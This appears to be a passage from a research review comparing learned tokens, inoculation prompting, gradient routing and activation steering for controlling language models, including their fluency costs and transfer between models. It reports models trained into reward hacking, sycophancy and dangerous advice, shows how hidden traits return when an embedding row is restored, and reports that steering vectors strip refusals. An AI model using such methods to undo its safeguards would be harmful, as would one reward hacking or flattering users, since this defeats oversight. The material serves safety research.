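To check what else the models learned, they added a harmless trait, a sentence of historical background, to both the harmful and the clean answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B on 5,000 examples each, three times per method.

The table shows the results for extreme sports, in the order Qwen, Gemma, OLMo. The second column is the share of misaligned answers to eight general questions when a user types the English label or a close variant. The third is the average danger of sports advice, from 0 to 1, under prompts that don't ask for it. The last is the share of answers that kept the historical background. Both versions with an English label also use clean examples, and the second uses the same larger set of them as the learned word.

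| Method | Misaligned under the typed label (%) | Danger without the label | Background kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2 / 38.7 / 1.7 | 0.89 / 0.77 / 0.43 | 90 / 95 / 50 |
| English label | 32.1 / 19.5 / 12.2 | 0.14 / 0.12 / 0.24 | 96 / 77 / 49 |
| English label, more clean examples | 27.9 / 14.6 / 7.2 | 0.13 / 0.11 / 0.21 | 97 / 86 / 59 |
| Learned word | 0.1 / 5.6 / 1.0 | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.22 | 99 / 89 / 49 |

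On Qwen, replacing the English label with the learned word cut misaligned answers from 32% to 0.1%. The methods are about equally safe without any label, so the benefit of the learned word is that it makes the behaviour harder for users to switch back on. The larger set of clean examples doesn't explain this difference, since the English label remains a strong trigger with the same examples.

The results on the other tasks are less clear. Those for financial advice closely match those for sports, except that OLMo kept the historical background in only 27% of answers, compared with 47% under the English label. For medical advice, misaligned answers on Qwen fell from 22% to 6.5%, but OLMo kept the background only 15% of the time. On a task about unpopular tastes in art, the two labels tied on Qwen and Gemma, where even the original models gave misaligned answers when asked for such tastes.

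### What the training of the word contributes

Since users can't type any newly added token, the obvious control is an untrained one. Africa and Holmes tested a token that kept the embedding of "thing", which their trained words also started from. They also used a small LoRA to train the English label on the same matched pairs, to see whether a label that users can type would benefit too. The figures are averages over sports and finance on all three models.

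| Label | Misaligned under the typed English label | Danger without the label |
|---|---|---|
| English | 17.9% | 0.126 |
| English, trained on the pairs | 25.7% | 0.123 |
| New token, untrained | 2.0% | 0.152 |
| New token, trained | 1.8% | 0.129 |

The untrained token protects against the typed English label almost as well as the trained word does. So most of the fall from 32% to 0.1% comes from moving the trait to any token outside the normal vocabulary, not from teaching that token a meaning. Training the English label itself only made it a stronger trigger.

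Training the token also lowered danger without the label from 0.152 to 0.129 on average, though the difference was clear in only three of the six cases. More importantly, it stopped ordinary words from working in place of the token. When the token was an untrained copy of "thing", typing the real word "thing" on Qwen raised danger by 0.47 above the original model's level, nearly as much as the token itself (0.52). With a randomly embedded token, typing just "z" raised danger by 0.27. Neither word brought the trait back after training on the pairs.

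Africa and Holmes also tried 21 typed prompts, including translations of the label, descriptions of the trait and malicious instructions. For sports and finance, none raised average danger by more than 0.02 above the original model. This measure may be too lenient, because it counts absurd advice as dangerous even though nobody would follow it. When they later counted only advice that was both dangerous and believable, one description of a coach who scorns safety rules raised the rate on Gemma by 37 percentage points. The trained word therefore protects well against typing the label, but less well against asking for the behaviour in other ways.

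### Where the learned word fails

The learned word was worse than the English label at preventing sycophancy. The training data showed an assistant agreeing with whatever solution the user proposed. When tested without a label, Qwen accepted wrong answers 27% of the time after training with the learned word, 18% after training with the English label, and 30% after training with no inoculation. OLMo had a similar but smaller problem. Africa and Holmes left out Gemma because it never became sycophantic.

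The fine-tuning changed the model's default behaviour, so the trait appears even when users don't type the label, and blocking the label can't prevent it. Poor training of the word doesn't explain this, since the word scored 90% on questions about its meaning.

For harassment, the English label is "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post:". When a user typed it, models inoculated with the learned word scored 41 to 54 out of 100 for harassment, compared with about 25 for models inoculated with the English label. The Qwen and OLMo scores partly reflect obedience, because the original models score 59 and 65 when given that instruction. Obedience in the original model doesn't explain the result for Gemma, whose score rose from 13 before fine-tuning to 54.

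Results were better on reward hacking, where a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task. On Qwen, replacing the English label with the learned word cut misaligned answers under the typed label from 14.7% to 1.6%. In a coding task, the same change cut the share of Qwen's solutions that worked only for the given test from 76% to 30%. But without any label, the share of such solutions ranged from 4% to 14% across four words trained in the same way, and Africa and Holmes found no reliable way to pick a good word in advance.

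### Hidden rather than deleted

Dangerous advice returned when Africa and Holmes put the learned word's row back into the finished Qwen and Gemma models, so inoculation had not removed the unwanted trait. Without the word, the fine-tuned models gave reckless answers a lower probability, relative to safe answers to the same request, than the original models did. Restoring the word raised the log-probability of reckless answers relative to safe ones by 32 to 72, a very large change.

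The fine-tuned model can therefore still give the bad advice, and has learned to give it after this word. That can be useful if a developer wants to keep a risky skill for trusted users. But anyone who has both the weights and the word's embedding row can undo the protection, and the retained ability may explain why stronger attacks recovered part of the trait on Gemma and OLMo. Activation measurements support the same account, since typed prompts didn't reproduce the state that the word creates.

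The word doesn't need to describe the trait for this to work. Before fine-tuning, putting the sports word in the system prompt made reckless answers barely more likely on Qwen and not at all more likely on Gemma. Most of the connection between the word and the trait forms in the second stage, when the harmful examples appear with the word.

### Giving the word its meaning earlier

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to establish the connection before the harmful fine-tuning began. They added a new quarantine token to a 120-billion-parameter base model and trained all its weights on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. The documents described AI systems that misbehave in "quarantine" mode and behave well outside it. The team then taught the model to hold conversations and fine-tuned it on risky advice, with system prompts placing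 it in quarantine mode.

Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% when the method wasn't used. Misalignment on broader tests fell from 41% to 17%. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more, did about as well on the broader tests, and didn't need the extra documents.

Ordinary words also crossed the boundary easily. The prompt "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode" raised the rate of risky advice to 51% without containing the new token, possibly because the training prompts surrounded the token with English, as in "You are an AI assistant in … mode", so the model could associate the behaviour with the sentence. Similarly, when Africa and Holmes added their word to an English label, the trait stayed associated with the English.

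More documents didn't reliably help. Of the amounts tested, 300 million tokens worked best, and with 1.8 billion the rate of risky advice rose to 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that too many examples may make the misbehaviour more prominent than the rule about when it applies. The method was not consistently effective on a model with 30 billion parameters and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. Misalignment also fell when the documents described a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking, so some of the benefit comes from having a special context rather than from what the documents say about safety.

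### Deleting the part that learned the behaviour

Gradient routing is meant to confine an unwanted behaviour to certain weights, which the developer then deletes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method, and its experiments included small networks learning to navigate a grid. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to language models under the name GRAFT. GRAFT adds two sets of new neurons to every MLP block, one to keep and one to discard. Examples that a monitor flags as bad update only the second set, while all other examples update both. The developer deletes the second set before deployment.

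GRAFT is designed to work with imperfect monitors. In one test, Qwen3-8B could cheat on arithmetic puzzles in three ways, and the monitor recognised only one. When training penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero after the deletion, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

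Africa and Holmes compared GRAFT with their learned word, flagging every harmful example. GRAFT leaked less of the unwanted trait in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and main task. On sports, GRAFT's average danger without a label was 0.08 on Qwen, 0.08 on Gemma and 0.11 on OLMo, compared with 0.12, 0.12 and 0.22 for the learned word. GRAFT doesn't use a label, so typing one can't bring the trait back.

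But the discarded neurons had also learned from the historical background in the harmful examples. GRAFT kept that background in 89% of Qwen's sports answers and only 13% of Gemma's, compared with 99% and 89% for the learned word. On OLMo, GRAFT kept it more often than the word did (76% versus 49%), so deletion doesn't always lose more background than hiding. The Gemma result may also overstate the loss from deletion, because every Gemma run became unstable at the recommended learning rate. Even after tuning, no rate kept the background in more than 19% of test answers.

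Africa and Holmes prefer the learned word when keeping the wanted behaviour matters more than containing the unwanted one. That advice assumes the developer can label every harmful example, as Africa and Holmes did. They didn't test what happens when some go unlabelled. Ward and colleagues built GRAFT to handle that situation.

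## Effects on fluency and other abilities

Inoculation with a learned word includes a round of fine-tuning, so it changes the model even for people who never use the word. If only the word's embedding is trained, the model computes the same next-token probabilities as before whenever the word doesn't appear, because it uses the same weights and the same embeddings for all other words. Hewitt and colleagues gave this guarantee when they first proposed learned words.

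A learned word embedding is guaranteed to leave the model's outputs unchanged only when the word is absent from the whole conversation, not just the latest message, because later positions can still attend to it. The model must also be unable to output the word, since a new row in the output matrix takes a little probability from every other token.

An operator can also switch off a steering vector completely by setting its strength to 0, but any text the model wrote under steering stays in the conversation and can influence later output. Merged fine-tuning can't be switched off this way because it affects every request.

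None of this tells us how well the model works while the control is on.

### Why strong steering ruins text

A model's later layers are trained on the activations that ordinary text produces. Adding a small steering vector usually keeps an activation within that range, but adding a large one can move it outside the range, where the later layers haven't been trained to respond sensibly.

Most steering methods also add the vector at every token. Each new position attends to earlier positions that the vector has already changed, is changed by the vector itself, and continues text that may already contain errors. A steering strength that is harmless for a one-token answer can therefore ruin a paragraph.

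Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, proposed measuring the trade-off between an intervention's success and the coherence of the text. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as the start of a diary entry or an introduction to a haiku, so that almost any topic could fit the answer. Even in this easy setting, interventions on the activations often made the text less coherent and did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt.

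### Keeping activations within their usual range

If the damage comes from leaving the normal range, an operator could measure that range and stop at its edge. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, do this separately for each token and layer. They collect activations from prompts on which the model shows the desired behaviour and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The distance of an activation x from this group is:

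d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance, which is larger for a given shift if activations rarely vary in that direction. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the group falls. The program uses the largest α for which d(h + αv) ≤ ε. If no α meets the limit, it uses the one that brings the activation closest to the group.

Suppose activations with the concept have mean (3, 1) and standard deviations of 1 in the first entry and 0.5 in the second, and the two entries are uncorrelated. Let v = (2, 0) and ε = 2. The table compares the adaptive method with a fixed strength of 2.

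| Original activation | Adaptive α | Result | Distance | Result at α = 2 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | (5, 1) | 2 | (5, 1) | 2 |
| (2.5, 1) | 1.25 | (5, 1) | 2 | (6.5, 1) | 3.5 |
| (5, 1) | 0 | (5, 1) | 2 | (9, 1) | 6 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | (3, 3) | 4 | (5, 3) | 4.5 |

The fixed strength suits the first activation but pushes the second and third far out of range. The last activation already has an unusual second entry, which this vector can't change.

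Vogels and colleagues first reduce the activations to a few main directions that together account for 40% of their variation, because distances become unreliable when activations have thousands of entries. They steer only at layers where the steering vector distinguishes the two kinds of prompt well.

The tests used free-form answers from six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A success score of 1 means steering changed every answer that lacked the target behaviour, 0 means no net change, and a negative score means the behaviour became rarer. The figures below are averages over the six models. MERA is an earlier adaptive method that sets the steering strength with a linear formula and doesn't cap it based on the normal range.

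| Method | Hallucination | Preference for quick rewards | Refusal task | Perplexity, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 4.75 |
| Fixed strength 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 4.29 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 4.57 |
| MERA | 0.27 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 7.66 |

The adaptive limit avoids MERA's collapse on the refusal task, where one of its answers consisted of fragments of the word "amphetamine" and repetitions of "here". But a fixed strength of 1 did almost as well on that task and produced text with lower perplexity. In-distribution steering does better overall because the fixed strengths barely worked on the other two tasks. Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed strengths, so tuning a fixed strength for each task might have closed much of the gap.

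The paper attributes MERA's collapse to its higher average strength, but that can't be the whole explanation. On Gemma-2-2B, MERA had the same average strength, 0.28, for refusal and for quick rewards, yet perplexity was 18.1 for refusal and 3.9 for quick rewards. How far steering moves the activation from its usual range probably matters more than the steering strength.

Staying in range doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its abilities, either. When Vogels and colleagues steered towards correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, four models improved, but the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 49%. The range check covers only the main directions of variation, so an activation can pass it and still be abnormal in other directions.

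### Low perplexity can hide bad text

Perplexity is a questionable measure of fluency because repetitive text is easy to predict. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) describe a model steered towards carrots that kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." They compared prompting, LoRA and three steering methods on four models, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, with 60 concepts. Across the combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and a judge's fluency ratings was zero. A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total, had a correlation of 0.81 with those ratings.

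Perplexity was a flawed measure of fluency partly because LoRA produced ornate but fluent prose, which is hard to predict. It may work better for comparing steering vectors with each other, and MERA's high perplexity clearly reflects broken text. But the small differences in perplexity between in-distribution steering and steering at fixed strengths are weak evidence of which reads better.

When steering brought out a concept in the base models, it made the text much less fluent and less relevant to the request. Prompting and LoRA brought out the concepts with less damage. The instruction-tuned models stayed fluent under steering, but mostly because it had little effect and the concept hardly appeared in their text. Macocco and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering. But AxBench's vectors do work on instruction-tuned models after a search for the best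 strength, so stronger steering might have brought out more of the concept here too, presumably with some loss of fluency.

The ranking changed when the aim was to reduce toxic language. All three steering methods did this better than prompting or LoRA, although the prompts were simple and toxicity was the only concept tested for removal.

### Steering only the start of an answer

If adding the steering vector repeatedly causes much of the damage, stopping early should reduce it. In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. They began steering at the final prompt token and either stopped after one or five tokens or continued to the end of the answer. The idea came from their theorems about matching a prompt's effect on an attention head, but the experiments use ordinary difference-in-means vectors and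 measure behaviour directly.

For three of the five tasks (refusing harmful requests, writing with positive sentiment and writing politely), Zhu and Zhu measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The other two tasks used MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model had to end with its answer either in a box, using a standard typesetting command, or in plain text, and Zhu and Zhu measured ability by whether the answer was correct.

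Zhu and Zhu tried simple addition and COAST, which rotates the activation to a chosen angle from the concept's direction while preserving the activation's length and disturbing other features as little as possible. For each case, they chose the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's ability score.

Across the four models, steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control from steering every token, and it preserved more of the model's ability. On OLMo 3 7B, steering one token generally preserved the most ability, while steering five gave more control with some loss of ability. Steering every token sometimes gave the most control. Gradually reducing the steering strength, or adapting it from token to token, didn't consistently work better than simply stopping early.

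Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave better control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that these models already tend to box mathematical answers, so only the request for plain text conflicts with their default. That would make steering most useful when an instruction conflicts with the model's usual behavior, though one pair of formats is not much evidence for a general rule.

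Steering only at the final prompt token can affect a refusal because the model then begins with "Sorry", and the rest of the answer follows from that. The effect on formatting tasks is more surprising because the model writes out its reasoning before it reaches the part that the vector is meant to control. Steering may have a lasting effect on the activations, or it may change the early text in a way that leads to the intended ending. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

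The comparison may be somewhat unfair to steering at every token. For simple addition, Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths, each ten times the last. The effects of steering add up over many tokens, so the best strength for a whole answer could easily lie between two of those values. Their 80% rule also lets a method reduce the model's ability score by up to a fifth during tuning, which many developers would consider too much.

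### Vectors trained to act on the prompt

Zhu and Zhu reused existing vectors, whereas Bao and colleagues trained vectors to act on four prompt tokens. The four-token vectors scored slightly higher on AxBench than vectors that act on every position, but the two kinds differed far more in their side effects. Bao and colleagues gave the models short versions of MMLU and of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, while steering them toward one of 50 unrelated concepts.

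The table shows the share of correct arithmetic answers and the AxBench overall score on the same questions. Both vectors use the preference loss.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: correct | Score | Gemma-2-9B: correct | Score | Qwen2.5-32B: correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 79.0% | – | 93.0% | – | 97.0% | – |
| Prompt | 61.0% | 1.03 | 88.6% | 1.33 | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Vector, every position | 5.6% | 0.70 | 4.2% | 0.75 | 6.9% | 0.90 |
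| Vector, four prompt tokens | 50.3% | 0.39 | 66.8% | 0.58 | 79.2% | 1.08 |

Steering at every position left the models almost unable to do arithmetic. Multi-step problems may be especially vulnerable because one wrong intermediate number makes the later steps wrong too. The damage on MMLU was smaller but still serious. Qwen's accuracy fell from 74% to 39% with the vector at every position, to 59% with the vector on four tokens, and to 64% with a prompt.

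The AxBench judge does not grade correctness, so wrong answers barely affect the scores. A vector can score 0.90 out of 2 even when 93% of the answers are wrong.

On the two Gemma models, the four-token vector preserved more arithmetic ability partly because it steered the answers less. The prompts average about 1,000 tokens, so steering only four tokens had a weaker effect. On Qwen, the four-token vector had both a higher steering score and far better arithmetic, so weaker steering does not explain the improvement there. Prompting did better than both vectors on every measure in this test, even on Qwen, where the four-token vector had narrowly beaten it on everyday instructions.

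Some loss may be unavoidable when a model has to work an irrelevant topic into a calculation. Even prompting lowered the smallest model's score by 18 percentage points. The drop was much smaller for the larger models, which suggests that they are better at calculating and including the topic at the same time.

### When steering makes a model misbehave more widely

A steering vector can also make a model less safe. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a vector can transfer the broad misbehaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning to a model with unchanged weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They added three times these average differences to the original model's activations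 at layers 22 to 25, throughout the prompt and for the first few tokens of the answer.

They repeated the procedure on five other models. The table shows what share of answers to harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark were both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
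| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The steered models gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned ones in every case, and their answers contained less stray computer code. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects on Qwen3.5-27B. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not produce a comparable increase in harmful answers, so the effect depends on the fine-tuning data.

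Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning it comes from, but their vectors change the activations much more than fine-tuning did. The residual stream is a running total, so the change at layer 25 already includes most of the change at layer 22. Adding three times the change at each of four neighbouring layers could therefore push the activations about twelve times as far as fine-tuning did.

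Increasing the strength eventually makes the text incoherent here too. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37% at 2.5, then fell to 0% at 5. It fell because the model had mostly stopped writing coherently, not because it had become safe again. Only 4 of its 313 answers at strength 5 were coherent enough to count.

The test also measures something narrower than emergent misalignment, a term that originally meant bad behaviour on innocent questions, sometimes from models that still refuse harmful requests. The test's requests are themselves harmful, so losing the ability to refuse could explain most of the results.

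These vectors came from models trained on harmful data, and few operators would use one by accident. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that is more worrying for ordinary steering. In one study, even random vectors weakened refusals. In another, vectors meant to improve compliance with output formats such as JSON made it easier for users to get around the model's safeguards. An operator who steers for something harmless should therefore check the model's refusals as well as its fluency.

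### Learned words have had few such tests

There is much less evidence about how using a learned word affects a model's other abilities. The words that Hewitt and colleagues trained for five AxBench concepts received nearly perfect fluency ratings. They added a norm penalty because of unusually large embeddings, which could cause trouble in other contexts, but they didn't test the words on a standard exam or a set of arithmetic problems.

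Radevski and colleagues had a language model rate answer quality from 1 to 5, but only for answers that met all the requirements. The ratings therefore show whether meeting the requirements lowered quality, but they don't measure the quality of answers that failed.

Sastre and Rosá came closest to a standard test of side effects when they had Llama 3.1 8B answer factual questions with their learned word for hallucinations in the prompt. The model gave fewer correct answers whether the prompt negated or asserted the word. A plain English instruction not to hallucinate reduced the number of correct answers slightly more, so the loss isn't specific to learned words.

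Negating the word and supplying the full definitions gave almost the same overall results but often led to different outcomes on the same question. Their agreement was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the negated word, the model correctly dated the founding of Virginia Commonwealth University to 1838, but with the definitions it said 1968. On a question about the pilot of the aircraft L'Oiseau Blanc, the model answered correctly with the definitions and incorrectly with the negated word.

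*Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) trained one token to stand in for a long system prompt and tested it on four models. The tests included GSM8K, but arithmetic is the task the token is meant to help with. With Llama-3.2-3B, the token did slightly better than the full prompt on both arithmetic and role-playing. A model can therefore still do multi-step reasoning with a learned embedding in its prompt, at least when the embedding was trained for that purpose.

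That doesn't show how the learned word affects arithmetic when it stands for something else, such as flattery or brevity. Adding "~short" to GSM8K questions would be a simple test, but it would need a comparison with the plain English instruction "Answer briefly". A short answer leaves less room for intermediate steps, so either version could reduce accuracy even if the learned word itself did no damage.

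## Reuse across prompts, tasks and models

A learned word or a steering vector takes some effort to make, so it is more useful if it keeps working on new questions, in other parts of a conversation and in other models. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a vector can work on nearly every question but be useless in the next version of the model.

### How often steering backfires

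Average scores can hide failures. Suppose a vector raises a behaviour by 3 points on two thirds of the inputs and lowers it by 1 point on the rest. The average gain is 1.67 points, even though the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on a third of the inputs.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to examine this input by input. They made difference-in-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about an assistant's personality and attitudes, in Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question, they computed:

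m = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

They did this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. If the line slopes downwards, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question. This happened for almost half of the questions in several of the datasets.

The answer format explains some of these failures. Although Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters, some vectors worked much better when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B. Balancing keeps the letter out of the vector, but it doesn't make the model equally responsive to both letters.

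Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the activations that predict when steering will fail. The study tested Llama 2 7B on 36 of these datasets, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per behaviour. At a strength of 1, steering lowered m on about a third of all questions, and the share for individual behaviours ranged from 3% to 50%. These figures include tiny decreases, so they overstate how often a user would notice a change.

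One predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences averaged to produce it. Suppose two pairs of examples give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine falls to 0.32, because the large entries cancel. The same cancellation appears in Braun's data, where individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

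The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the vector. Braun projects every activation onto the vector's direction and computes:

d′ = |mean with the behaviour − mean without it| ÷ √[(variance with + variance without) ÷ 2]

Behaviours that scored higher on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer backfires. Both measures use only the training activations, so an operator can check them before steering. However, they compare whole behaviours and can't identify the individual questions on which a vector will fail.

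High agreement doesn't guarantee successful steering either. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. These additions made the differences agree much more closely, but no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others, and steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions. The agreement probably rose because all the positive prompts contained the same instruction, which would make the differences similar whether or not they captured the behaviour.

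A third predictor uses the model's unembedding matrix. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applies this matrix to the activations at each layer and counts how often the top-scoring token is the right answer. Across 24 sets of questions with two possible answers, a set's highest accuracy at any layer predicted its strongest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama 8B, steering raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points for continents but typically changed it by less than one point for concepts related to parity.

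These sets were matched in format and size. When Billa compared five sets that differed in format, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The method also needs single-token answers, so it may not work for flattery or brevity. On factual questions, steering had no effect at the middle layers and worked only at late ones, so the usual advice to steer near the middle doesn't suit every concept.

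### What is missing for learned words

The main studies of learned words don't report how often a word backfires. Hewitt and colleagues published averages over 100 questions for each of their seven simple concepts, which limit how many answers could have stayed at the default. Answers averaged 787 words by default and 54 with the word for short answers. At most six of the 100 could have stayed at the usual length, because seven would push the average above 54. For refusals, the average rating was about 8.7 out of 10, so as many as 14 answers could have stayed at the default rating of 1.3 if all the others scored 10.

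These limits look better than a failure rate of one third, but they come from easier concepts and a more lenient measure, which ignores small changes in the wrong direction. When Hewitt and colleagues did compare answers with the model's usual ones, their jointly trained word for shorter answers succeeded only 74% of the time.

Berthon and colleagues set a harder test by combining learned words with unfamiliar operations, but their accuracy figures don't measure how often a learned word made the answer worse.

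A fair comparison would use Tan and colleagues' questions, add a request for an answer with the learned word, and record the change in m for each question. It should also test a request in plain English, because ordinary prompts can also have the opposite of their intended effect.

### New places in a conversation

A learned word can go wherever ordinary text can, without any new code. A developer can put it in the system prompt, or a user can apply it to one part of a request, as in "Give me a ~short summary, then explain the details in full." Berthon and colleagues either replace an existing word with it or put it at the end of a phrase such as "Sort these numbers using".

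A learned word can be put into a new sentence, but the model may not follow that sentence. Words trained in one sentence lost about a quarter of their effect when the wording changed. There is also little evidence that adverbs can adjust a learned word's strength. In the proof of concept on Gemma 2B, "extremely" and "extremely not" produced average ratings only 0.6 points apart on a five-point scale, even though the requests were opposites.

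To steer only the summary, an operator needs a program that detects where the summary begins and ends and adds the vector only between those points. The steered positions still influence later ones through attention, so the explanation may also come out shorter. A learned word has this problem too, but the model can use the surrounding sentence to work out which part the word applies to.

Tan and colleagues tested whether vectors computed with a neutral prompt still work with prompts that encourage or discourage the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the neutral prompt were generally easy to steer with the others, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the effect was weaker on average when the prompt changed. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people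 usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

The advantage of a steering vector is that its strength is a number. An operator can set it to 0.7 or let the user adjust it with a slider, which allows finer control than adverbs such as "slightly" and "very". The effect may not be proportional to the strength, because behaviour can change abruptly when the model is about equally likely to show it or not, and high strengths ruin the text. A developer could try to weaken a learned word in a similar way by blending its embedding with that of a neutral word, but its training doesn't ensure that the blends would behave like weaker versions of the concept.

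### Moving a control to another model

An English prompt has roughly the same meaning across models that can process English, but a learned embedding or steering vector is a list of numbers that has meaning only in one model's coordinates. Suppose models A and B behave identically and their activations have two entries each, but B stores those entries in reverse order. The vector (2, 0) in A would have to become (0, 2) in B. Copied unchanged, it would push B towards a different concept. Real models can also have vectors of different lengths, which makes copying impossible.

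Researchers get round this by fitting a map between the two models. They run both on the same texts and find the matrix M and offset b that best predict B's activations from A's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Adding v to h_A changes the prediction from M h_A + b to M h_A + Mv + b. The offset b cancels out, so the corresponding steering vector in B is Mv.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) used such maps to steer the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with vectors from the two-billion-parameter one. For example, a vector for dogs turned an unrelated continuation into one about a dog-catcher. The hypothesis assumes that the models share a tokenizer and training data. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map to the models' unembedding tables instead of their activations. In most cases, vectors from the one- and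 three-billion-parameter Llama 3 models had similar effects in the eight-billion-parameter model.

Steering vectors can partially transfer between models from different families. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026), Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 neutral texts unrelated to the concepts being transferred. They then moved difference-in-means vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment between every pair of models, in both directions. For a fair comparison, they set the strengths so that each vector changed predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

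| What they moved | Share of the receiving model's own result |
|---|---|
| Steering vector, truthfulness and sentiment | 44–93% |
| Steering vector, "I don't know" answers | 30–79% |
| Probe, truthfulness and sentiment | 81–91% |
| Probe, whether the model can answer | 89–96% |

The probe figures are shares of their accuracy above chance. Probes look especially good here because the receiving models' own probes are nearly perfect, which leaves little room for differences. On a measure without that ceiling, transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment keep 65–79% and still outperform the vectors in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fit truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so some of the vectors' losses may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

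*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a stricter map that can only rotate vectors, fitting it on some words and testing it on others.

Learned embeddings have had less attention. *PromptEmbedder* (2026), which generates soft prompts for models that turn text into embeddings, trains a small adapter for each new model because the generated vectors don't fit directly. A newer version of the same model may be similar enough not to need an adapter. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), one to three tokens trained to help Qwen3-VL-8B detect objects in images also raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 100 when loaded into it unchanged.

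That is weak evidence, because in the original model the tokens beat prompts by 1.7 to 3.4 points, while repeated training runs varied by 20–28%. The transferred tokens also came from a version of the experiment that used the test data to choose their position in the input. A more promising route is to have the model describe its learned tokens in English and use the description as a prompt. In the same study, such descriptions matched the best automatic method for finding prompts when used on the original model. Hewitt and colleagues found that "lack", an odd synonym that Gemma gave for one learned word, also shortened answers in a Gemini model.

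Prompts that help one model don't always help another, especially if they were optimised for the first. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models improved average accuracy on chess puzzles, 16 reduced it and two made no difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found mostly neutral or negative results on a test of logical inference, with an average change in accuracy of −1.4%. A simple request for a short answer probably transfers better because it is less closely fitted to one model's weaknesses.

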